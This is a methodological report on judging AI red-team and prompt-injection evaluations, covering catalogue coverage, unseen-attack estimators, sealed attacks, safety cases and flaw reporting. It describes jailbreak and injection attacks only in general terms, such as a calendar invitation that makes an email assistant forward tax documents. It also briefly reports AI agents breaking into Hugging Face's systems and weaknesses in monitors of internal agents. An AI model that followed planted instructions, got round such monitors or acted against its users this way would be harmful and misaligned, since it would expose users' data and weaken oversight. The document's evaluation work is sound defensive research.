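An evaluator should first ask whether the catalogue follows from the system's threat model. For an email assistant, this means listing every place where a stranger can put text, every action the assistant can take and everything worth stealing. The list should include the ordinary software around the model. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent tool with more than 1,400 rules for finding known vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure and at least 26 methods of transforming jailbreak prompts. The rules can find an exposed server but can't show whether the model resists jailbreaks.

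The evaluator should then find out which combinations the developer tested and how it distributed its attempts. Suppose that 3,000 attacks from 30 classes all fail. If the developer made 100 attempts in each class, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3% per class. If it made 2,913 attempts in one class and only 3 in each of the others, the bound for each of those 29 classes is 63%, even though the number of failed attacks and the number of classes covered are the same.

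The strength of the attacks in each class also matters, because a developer could fill every class with weak ones. Even a strong general attacker may not explore each class thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation. The evaluator should therefore ask for the result for the worst class as well as the average.

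Old attacks can make a system look stronger than it is. Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates, partly because some attacks were several years old and newer models may resist them better. The evaluator should also ask who wrote the attacks, because people who overlooked a class of attack when building the defence may also leave it out of the catalogue.

Finally, evaluators can ask which classes the developer excluded and why. Maple and colleagues, for example, left out requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, because their standard allows full answers as long as the model adds a disclaimer. The researchers saw little value in testing whether a jailbreak could remove the disclaimer, since someone who uses a jailbreak has already decided to ignore it.

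The two most fully described tests in this section would give these answers:

| Question | MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | AutoPI against Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threat model? | A user sends one text prompt and knows nothing about the system's internals | A stranger plants text that an agent reads, and knows the user's task |
| Which combinations? | Unpublished, including which attacks the testers applied to which requests | One sub-technique per attack, with deliberate mixtures left for later |
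| How much effort per class? | Attack settings chosen for their success against three development models | Up to 529 attempts per scenario, with revision after failures |
| How recent are the attacks? | Published attacks, some several years old | New text for each scenario, based on a 2026 taxonomy |
| Who wrote them? | Researchers, practitioners and community members | Qwen3.6-35B, the same model as the target |
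| What is excluded? | Several turns, images, agents and attacks that need inside access | Choosing where to inject, images, audio and strings found by automated search |

### Can a catalogue include attacks that nobody has published?

A common objection is that a taxonomy records only what researchers have already published, while a capable attacker may use something new. OpenAI's experience supports this, since a developer could have tested every class in its catalogue and still missed the imitated-reasoning injections that GPT-Red discovered. A catalogue can also miss published papers. Iyer and colleagues found that their collection contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited by an independent survey. Their taxonomy included the techniques from the other 18 through other papers, but this comparison could not detect techniques that nobody had written about.

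Given this objection, evaluators cannot claim that a catalogue is complete, but it is still useful for them to state its known gaps. A company that knows nobody has tested an agent against attacks on the agent's memory can commission a test or switch the memory off. An overall attack success rate alone would give it no reason to do either.

A catalogue can also suggest attacks that its authors have not found in the literature. Of the 507 classes in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 106 had no example in the papers they collected. They added these classes, including an injection hidden in a calendar invitation, from other security literature or by reasoning about threats. Chang and colleagues went further by combining known properties into new attacks, seven of which worked.

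Both methods still depend on properties that someone has thought to list. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their nine properties leave out whether an attack arrives as text, image or audio, and whether it can spread from one agent to another. They can add these two, but they can't tell from the list how many others are missing. Estimating that number requires evidence of how often testers still find something new.

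## How much of the attack space remains unseen?

Ecologists who survey a rainforest have to estimate how many species they have missed. In one survey, 102 researchers collected 129,494 insects, spiders and other arthropods from less than half a hectare and counted 6,144 species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for bugs. It treats each input as an animal and each kind of program behavior as a species. For an attack suite, each successful attack can be treated as an animal and its attack class as the species.

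These methods assume that the rare species in a sample contain almost all the information about the missing ones. If a test has found every class dozens of times, another class equally easy to find would probably have turned up already, but if it has found many classes only once, it has probably missed some others.

### Counting the classes found once

Suppose an attack suite has produced 200 successful attacks on an email assistant. The attacks fall into 40 classes, of which 12 contain only one attack and 6 contain two.

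The Good-Turing estimator, which dates from Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next success belongs to a class nobody has seen yet:

classes seen once / all successes = 12 / 200 = 6%

This works because the developer can compare each of the 200 successes with the other 199 to see whether its class appears among them. For 12 successes, or 6%, it does not. At that rate, the developer can expect to need about 17 more successes to find a new class.

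The 6% is a share of successes, not attempts. If the suite needed 10,000 attempts to get its 200 successes, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new working class is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%. The 6% estimate is also rough. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the sample size. With 200 successes, this only guarantees a typical error below about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

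The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound for the total number of classes. If S is the number of classes seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52

By this estimate, the suite has found at most about 77% of the classes it could find. The 12 missing classes would account for only about 6% of future successes because each is rarely found. Chao1 is accurate when the unseen classes and those seen once are about equally easy to find, and otherwise tends to be too low. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 43 to 85 for the total number of classes.

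The estimate depends on how people label the attacks. If 6 of the 12 classes seen once are common classes under unfamiliar names, the suite has found 34 classes, with 6 seen once and 6 seen twice, and the estimate drops from 52 to 37. Classes that are too broad hide variety. In Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 60 classes each covered more than ten distinct techniques, and the largest covered 126.

A developer can check the estimate by continuing the test. If u is the estimated number of unseen classes, the expected number of new classes in the next m successes is

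u × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (nu + f₁))ᵐ]

With u = 12, n = 200 and m = 200, the expected number of new classes in the next 200 successes is about 8. If 20 appeared instead, the developer would know that the estimate was too low or that the search had changed.

Both estimators assume that successes are independent draws, that the chance of finding each class stays the same throughout the test, and that each success belongs to only one class. The estimates also cover only attacks that the search can reach. Böhme compares this limit to a net that can't trap species smaller than its mesh. For example, a suite that plants text only in emails can't provide an estimate for calendar invitations, however many successes it has.

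### How well have the estimates worked for software?

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images, and counted the paths the inputs took through the program. The last column below gives the Chao1 estimates calculated from his counts.

| Time | Paths found | Found once | Found twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | About 5,200 |
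| 7 days | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | 5,408 |

The 12-hour estimate looks too high. The 24-hour estimate was too low, since it implied that about 107 paths were missing and the fuzzer went on to find about 300 more. Even so, the estimates were more useful than the time since the last discovery, which was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, although new paths had become much rarer by then. A red team that stops because it has found nothing new for two days is relying on the same unreliable signal.

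Böhme's main experiment ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. Within the first 12 hours, the estimated total for four programs came within 10% of the reference value, which was the estimate after 100 hours. The other two programs took 48 hours. Because the reference value was also an estimate, these results show that the estimates stabilized but not whether they were accurate.

A longer run on one of these programs, libxml2, provides a better check. Böhme's averages after 48 hours imply a total of roughly 9,900 paths, and those after 100 hours imply roughly 11,600. After 800 hours, the fuzzer had found 10,846 on average, so the first estimate was too low. The second may still be right.

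A search can also appear finished when it isn't. One fuzzing campaign on libjpeg-turbo levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. Jumps like this can happen when a fuzzer guesses a special value the program requires and so reaches new code. Something similar could happen in AI testing if an attacker model finds a trick that makes a whole family of attacks possible.

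Later research found errors in both directions. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that Good-Turing can greatly overestimate the chance of finding something new when one input can belong to many classes. In its example, the 100th run of a program enters a rarely used branch and covers about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen only once, and their estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

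The same correction would matter for a catalogue that gives each attack several labels. A successful email that combines four techniques seen nowhere else adds four to the count of techniques seen once, even though it is only one surprising success.

Estimates of the total number of classes tend to err the other way. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that earlier evaluations found them systematically too low. They suspect feedback is the cause. Modern fuzzers build on inputs that have already reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular path or bug changes during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. It also arises when an attacker model revises its attacks after seeing the results.

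One proposed remedy is to trust the estimate only after the search has found as many classes twice as it has found once. The invented suite, with 12 classes seen once and 6 seen twice, has not reached that point. Attanayake and colleagues published a plan to test this rule but had no results yet.

These questions are hard to settle because nobody knows how much code is reachable in a large program. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) therefore planned to test 12 estimators on artificial programs whose reachable code is known. For real programs, they proposed grouping the same data into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes, and checking whether the estimate changes. The interval length shouldn't affect the estimate, so a large change would be a warning sign. A red team could do the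 same check with its own records by counting its discoveries per hour and then per day.

### What the overlap between two teams shows

Capture-recapture uses two searches. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. The same arithmetic works for two reviewers looking for bugs in the same code, or for two red teams.

In an invented example, an internal team finds 40 classes of working attack and an external team finds 25, with 10 in common. The external team has found 10 of the internal team's 40 classes, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all classes, its 25 finds imply a total of 100:

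40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Together the teams know 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 classes, so about 45 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. The uncertainty is large because the teams have so few classes in common. A common version of the formula for small samples gives a total of 96, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 132.

The calculation assumes that one team's chance of finding a class is the same whether or not the other team found it. If both teams learned from the same papers and use the same attack tools, they will tend to find the same classes. With 20 classes in common instead of 10, the estimate falls to 50, even if the true total is 100. If the internal team had found everything the external team found, the estimate would be 40, and the internal catalogue would appear complete.

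Teams that never communicate can still produce an estimate that is too low, because some attacks are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 20 easy classes of attack, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones, which each team finds 10% of the time. Each team would find 26 classes on average, with 17 in common. The estimate would be 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40, although the actual total is 100.

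Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If the internal team attacks the assistant through email and the external team through calendar invitations, they may have only two classes in common, and the estimate rises to 500. Repairs between the two tests also reduce the overlap, because the second team can't find a weakness that no longer exists. Inconsistent labels reduce it too. If the teams have 15 classes in common but gave 5 of them different names, the estimate is 100 instead of 67.

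Public benchmarks illustrate both errors. Iyer and colleagues compared benchmarks on a grid of 24 cells, where InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. Treating them as two searches gives an estimated total of 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 cells, as if no others existed. HarmBench covers four cells, none of which AgentDojo covers, so the same calculation for those two benchmarks means dividing by zero.

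Overlap between two teams' findings is useful evidence of how many weaknesses remain unseen only if the teams attack the same version with the same scope, choose their methods separately, and don't share findings until both have finished. One person should then label all the attacks without knowing which team wrote them. If two such teams find mostly the same weaknesses, there are probably few others that teams like them would find. If they find mostly different ones, many probably remain.

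### Has anyone used these methods on AI red-team results?

No published study seems to apply Good-Turing, Chao1 or capture-recapture to attacks found by AI red teams. *SENECA* (2026) uses a similar method, estimating unseen outcomes to measure diversity in small samples. It applies the method to problems such as counting insects and detecting incorrect answers from language models, but not to attacks.

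Red-team papers usually describe the variety of their findings. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures how evenly the discovered vulnerabilities are spread across types of consequence, methods of injection and places where the attacker planted the text. Its score is highest when every listed category is equally common, so a category missing from the list can't lower it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures, including how many of six threat categories the attacks triggered and how much new attacks differ from known ones, but none of the six estimates what the search missed.

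Iyer and colleagues come closest to measuring a discovery rate for AI attacks. The share of newly reported attacks that extended their taxonomy peaked at 26.9% in late 2023, then fell to about 18% and has stayed there, so researchers have clearly not run out of new attacks. But this rate isn't a Good-Turing estimate for any particular system. Researchers publish attacks because they are new, whereas criminals willingly reuse old ones, and the automated process that read the papers may have missed some earlier attacks.

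A developer could estimate the number of unseen attack classes with little extra work. Most reports give the number of classes with at least one success, and the estimators also need the number of classes found exactly once and the number found exactly twice. Damianakis and Psounis have released the attacks that AutoPI generated, so others could make these counts. The results would still be hard to interpret because AutoPI works through a fixed list of 132 sub-techniques, so its attacks can't show how many techniques are missing from the list.

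Another difficulty is that a well-defended system may yield too few successful attacks for a useful count. Fuzzing researchers avoid this problem by counting program paths, which are far more common than bugs. An evaluator could similarly count the different sequences of actions an assistant takes under attack, but nobody has shown that rare sequences predict undiscovered weaknesses.

### Attackers do not sample at random

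The main objection to these estimates is that an attacker chooses what to try. A search that is rewarded for every success tends to return to whatever worked before. Damianakis and Psounis report a comparison from *ASPIRE* in which a search that only refined known attacks succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% vs. 40.0%) but found fewer unique vulnerabilities (24 vs. 81).

This behavior can make a test look more complete than it is. If the attacker in the first example repeats its favorite trick until it has 1,800 more successes, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 12 / 200, or 6%, to 12 / 2,000, or 0.6%, even though the developer has learned nothing about other classes. The lower figure correctly estimates the chance that this attacker's next success will belong to a new class, but a different attacker may deliberately avoid every known class.

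An attack can also be hard to discover but easy to use. The estimators treat a class as rare if the search seldom produces it, but once someone has thought of the attack, it may work every time, and anyone who reads about it can copy it. Because one reliable technique is enough to steal the tax documents, a system can be insecure even if only 0.1% of the successes in a test would belong to unseen classes.

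The estimates are therefore more convincing as a warning than as reassurance. If a catalogue has many classes seen only once, or two independent teams found few of the same attacks, the developer has good reason to keep searching. A low estimate shows only that this kind of search is finding little that is new. Someone who searches differently may still succeed, so the sensible response may be to change the attacker or the entry point.

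### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

A developer can also directly test how well the defence generalises to unfamiliar attacks by leaving one family of attacks out of training and then attacking the system with that family. This doesn't require an estimate of how many families exist.

For example, a developer could sort its attacks into six families and train six versions of a filter, leaving out a different family each time. Suppose attacks from familiar families succeed in 3% of attempts, while attacks from the left-out family succeed in 20% on average and 45% in the worst case. The filter evidently relies heavily on training on similar attacks. A random split of the same attacks would hide this, because every family would appear in both training and testing.

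Damianakis and Psounis describe a study of prompt injection in which researchers added automatically generated attacks, most of which followed two templates, to a model's training. This made the model slightly more vulnerable to an attack family it had not seen, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite evidence that, for a fixed amount of training data, a wider range of jailbreak techniques makes models more robust to unseen jailbreaks.

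A test can leave out an entry point rather than a technique. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, but early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. A test limited to tool results would have shown the improvement but missed this problem.

Keeping an attacker out of training doesn't necessarily keep out a whole family of attacks. For example, the separate attacker that OpenAI kept out of training for GPT-6 Astra may use many of the same techniques as GPT-Red.

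Attack families are hard to separate cleanly because real attacks often combine techniques. The developer has to remove every training example that contains the left-out technique, including those that mix it with others. The underlying language model's training data may also include descriptions of the technique from the internet. Missed examples and this earlier exposure both make the defence look better at handling new attacks than it is.

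Retraining a large model for every family would be expensive, though a developer could do it with a smaller model or a filter. This would test the training method rather than the released version, which would normally learn from all the families. Each left-out family is also one that somebody has already discovered, so a defence that works against all six may still fail against a seventh that resembles none of them.

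## How can the two kinds of test support one security claim?

No catalogue can include every attack, so a developer that makes a claim about security has to say which attackers the claim covers. Nobody can test the statement "our email assistant is secure", but a developer could test this invented claim:

> A skilled attacker with 40 working hours and $5,000 for computing, who can email the user but can't see the assistant's reasoning, has less than a 10% chance of finding an email that makes version 3.2 send the user's tax documents to a stranger in at least half of attempts.

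The claim specifies an attacker, a budget, a system version and a goal. It also sets a minimum success rate for an attack to count, so one success in 10,000 attempts would not refute it.

### Which evidence supports which part

Suppose five independent teams that fit this description search for 40 hours each and find nothing. If each team had a 45% chance of success, all five would fail about 5% of the time. Five failures therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that such a team's chance of success is less than 45%. To support a claim of less than 10% at the same confidence, 29 teams would have to fail, which would take 1,160 hours of skilled work. A developer that can afford only five teams should make the weaker claim.

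An internal suite can't replace these searches. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes automated misuse tests as broad and repeatable, but limited in modeling the back-and-forth of real misuse. The suite is more useful for other parts of the claim.

| Part of the claim | What the developer can show | What needs outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks rarely work on version 3.2 | Success rates from many attempts in each class | A check of the judge and the counts |
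| A skilled person is unlikely to find a new attack in 40 hours | Results from an attacker model, as partial evidence | Searches by people who didn't build the defence |
| The attacker can only send emails | A list of every place where a stranger can put text | A search for places missing from the list |
| Users get the version that testers attacked | Records of the software and its settings | An attack on the released product |

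FAR.AI's comparison of models comes close to this kind of claim. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who combines 67 known building blocks at random to find a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the 72 forbidden requests in one domain, such as biology. Finding one costs about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For models on which 1,000 random combinations produced no such jailbreak, they report a statistical lower bound on the cost.

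The prices apply only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and doesn't revise attacks in response to the model's answers. Results depend heavily on the attacker. In the tests on Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose.

### A combined programme

A developer can use both kinds of test in sequence. For the email assistant, the sequence might look like this:

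1. The developer runs its internal suite, repairs what it can and settles on a version for outsiders to attack.
2. An external team searches for new attacks and records its hours and attempts. It finds that a calendar invitation can make the assistant forward documents.
3. The developer reproduces the attack and measures how often it works, say in 14 of 20 attempts.
4. The developer repairs the weakness and checks that the assistant still handles ordinary invitations.
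5. The person who found the attack tries it on the repaired version, along with any variations they can think of.
6. The developer adds the attack and its variations to the suite as a regression test.
7. A different team starts a fresh search on the repaired version without knowing what the first team found.

Majumdar and colleagues also tell organisations to check that fixes don't introduce new problems, and they warn that red teaming without this follow-up is performative. If the fix involves training, the developer has to choose the training examples carefully. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that an attack's success rate only weakly predicts how much using that attack in a defence improves a model's safety. The attacks that help most individually also don't necessarily make the best set.

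The finder's retest and the fresh search can reveal different problems. The finder understands the weakness, so is well placed to notice if the repair blocks only the original wording. The new team may find an unrelated weakness that the first team would not have looked for. AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, but it searched GPT-5.6 again after repairs and kept finding universal jailbreaks.

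The number of test rounds matters as much as the last result. Suppose each repair fixes only the attack that testers just found, so every new search has a 70% chance of finding another. Over five rounds, there is an 83% chance that at least one search finds nothing. A developer that stops then and reports only the last search could announce a clean result for a system that is still weak.

### Why some attacks should stay sealed

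Adding an outside finding to the suite can raise an assistant's score without making the assistant much more secure. Suppose a suite contains 1,000 attacks and the assistant resists 980, or 98.0%. After outsiders discover the calendar attack, the developer writes 100 variations, all of which work, and the score drops to 89.1%. The developer then trains the assistant until every variation fails, and the score rises to 98.2%.

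The assistant now scores higher than it did before the external test, but it may only have learned to recognise invitations with similar wording. The same instruction in a shared document might still work. To find out, the developer can set aside some of the external testers' attacks, never show them to the people who build the safeguards, and test the assistant on them. The most useful attacks to set aside use a different technique or entry point from the ones in training.

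Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, similarly recommend that the team developing the safeguards not see the forbidden requests used in a test. MLCommons splits the prompts in its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, into a public practice set and a private official set. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks in the consortium's jailbreak benchmark secret because developers could train against published attacks and because publication would help real attackers.

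Sealing is harder to justify when an attack works on a product that people already use, because they remain exposed while the attack is kept secret. Maple and colleagues suggest telling the developer how the failure generally works and which protection it affects, while withholding the exact test attacks. After the developer repairs the weakness, testers can use the sealed attacks to check whether the repair also stops attacks the developer hasn't seen. If the flaw is severe, the developer may need the full attack immediately, in which case the testers will have to write new ones to seal.

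Sealed attacks also become less informative with use. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a filter on 100 sealed attacks, and each version's true rate of letting such attacks through is 10%. By chance, the best-scoring version will probably let through only about five. If the developer published that score, it would report about half the true rate. Testing the chosen version once on a second sealed set would correct the error.

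### Letting outsiders inspect the suite

Secrecy makes a result harder for others to check, so Maple and colleagues keep the attacks, answers, human labels and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers to inspect. So far, a member organisation of the consortium has reviewed how they implemented the attacks, which is a useful check but not a fully independent one.

A developer could let outsiders check its internal suite. The outsiders could look through the catalogue for missing classes of attack, rerun a random sample of attacks, and grade a sample of results without seeing the judge's verdicts. This should cost much less than a new search for attacks.

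Checking a random sample of the attacks a judge scored as failures can expose a bad judge but can't confirm a very low success rate. Suppose 2% of those attacks had really succeeded. A sample of 300 would contain at least one such mistake 99.8% of the time. If only 0.1% had succeeded, the sample would contain a mistake just 26% of the time, even though an error of that size could triple a reported success rate of 0.05%.

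The automated judge deserves attention because it can miss successful jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's work, Timm and colleagues had red-teamers on their own team label 600 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with 89.0% of the labels. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the measured success rate of 75% at which it counts as universal.

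The judge seems to miss fewer successes when a jailbreak is strong. It missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology, so if its misses were spread evenly, even a perfect universal jailbreak would average only 67% there. Yet the testers found ten that passed the 75% mark on Grok 4.3. Some jailbreaks that should have passed may still have scored below the mark, which weakens the finding that none worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed successes but argue that they don't change how the models compare.

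Inspectors can verify that the developer ran the tests it reports, on the version it names, and scored them sensibly. They may also notice a gap in the catalogue. But they can't tell whether a skilled attacker with a new idea would succeed, because nobody has looked for new attacks.

Few outsiders can make such checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to companies' internal evaluation results as highly limited and dependent on the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's safety framework 10% for third-party replication, because the framework mentions outside evaluators but does not state that they will repeat the company's own tests.

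A company can widen access by placing evaluators inside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents comparable to what employees doing similar work have. The proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally, but evaluators with this access could also inspect an attack suite.

The first two trials were small. In March 2026, one person from the research organisation METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data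 directly, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

A developer who knows that an attack takes more than 40 hours to find still has to work out whether that is enough to prevent harm. Clymer and colleagues try to connect the time an attack takes to the harm that could result with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example concerns an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The safety case's main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold set in advance.

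The argument starts with a red-team test. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get the AI system to answer as many as possible. The developer plots the number of answers against the time each person spent evading the safeguards. The developer doesn't ban the red-teamers' accounts during the test, so it adds the time they would have lost to a ban, which a separate team estimates.

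If Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, then

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In this equation, p is the chance that the novice succeeds after a given amount of time. The equation assumes that safeguards add E(r) to the time needed to get r answers but don't change how useful the answers are. The developer then averages p over the amounts of time that novices are willing to spend, and multiplies the result by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

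The model takes three kinds of input. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the time people would spend, the damage, and the chance of success without AI. Tests of dangerous capabilities inform their estimate of how much an unprotected assistant would help. The red team supplies E(r).

In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt the harmful project. To have a 10% chance of success, each needs answers to 300 requests, which takes 60 days at five requests a day. Half would spend that long, so the unprotected assistant leads to an average of 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 success per year. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, and only one person in ten would spend 150 days, the average falls to 0.2. If an average of 0.05 attempts per year would succeed without the assistant, the unprotected assistant adds 0.95 successes per year and the protected one adds 0.15.

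The weakest assumption is that the delay will stay as long as the red team measured. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that a novice can apply in a day, the delay in the example falls from 90 days to one, and the average returns to almost one success per year. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. The developer also commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month of learning that the risk may exceed the threshold.

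In their example simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, leaving enough time to respond. That figure depends on the chosen inputs, and a month would be far too long for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out. AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 also suggest that repairs may not be enough. If so, the developer would have to restrict access.

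Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and admit that some "are false", although they argue that a developer can make them all conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The invented example therefore has 20 attempts with or without the assistant, but an assistant that makes the project look feasible could lead more people to try it.

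The estimate also depends on how hard the red team tries, since an unmotivated team makes safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues propose paying red-teamers for successful attacks and making sure they hold no shares in the developer. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

No developer appears to have published a completed version of this safety case in 2026, and no one seems to have published a detailed critique. The public summary of OpenAI's internal safeguards report for GPT-5.6 includes threat models, test results and the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't convert the results into a numerical estimate of the remaining risk.

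### What a report should state

Readers can weigh a test only if the report describes it in enough detail. For the email assistant, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version 3.2, from 1 to 12 June, and the repaired version 3.3, from 20 to 30 June |
| Safeguards | Input filter and confirmation prompt on, account bans off |
| Access | Testers saw which filter blocked an attempt, but not the assistant's reasoning |
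| Effort | Five people for 40 hours each, with $5,000 of computing per person |
| Attempts | 6,200, with one attack that worked in 14 of 20 repetitions |
| Catalogue | 30 attack classes, with at least 100 attempts in each |
| Exclusions | Images, and attacks split across several emails |
| Judge | Software that detects outgoing documents, with 300 results checked by hand |
| Payment and control | The developer paid, and could remove only the text of working attacks |
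| Retests | The finder spent 8 hours on version 3.3, then a new team searched for 40 hours |

The testers should also keep a record of the test environment. Irregular, the security firm whose hacking exercise reached a real website, later traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario. A commentary in SC Media argues that testers should record the software version, network settings, model and safeguards for every run. If they later discover a fault, they can tell each customer whether it affected that customer's results. The record would also help if someone found that a safeguard had been off during a red-team test.

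A public report has to leave out working attacks, but it can explain what is missing. Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer remove sensitive information while the evaluator controls the text and states whether the missing material matters to the conclusions. Timm and colleagues published a redacted report and offer the full version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers.

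### When someone finds a flaw after release

Long after testing ends, a user or researcher can discover an attack that refutes the developer's security claim. To fix the flaw, the developer has to know what the person did and on which system. Longpre and colleagues found that existing reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and that most ask for the model's name but not its exact version or how the person accessed it, both of which developers said they need.

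FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system blocks the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

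A report that names version 3.2 of the email assistant and lists the steps of the attack would let the developer try to reproduce it immediately. If the attack works reliably under the conditions the published claim covers, the developer should withdraw or narrow the claim until the repair has passed a retest and a new search for attacks. Security researchers have used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.
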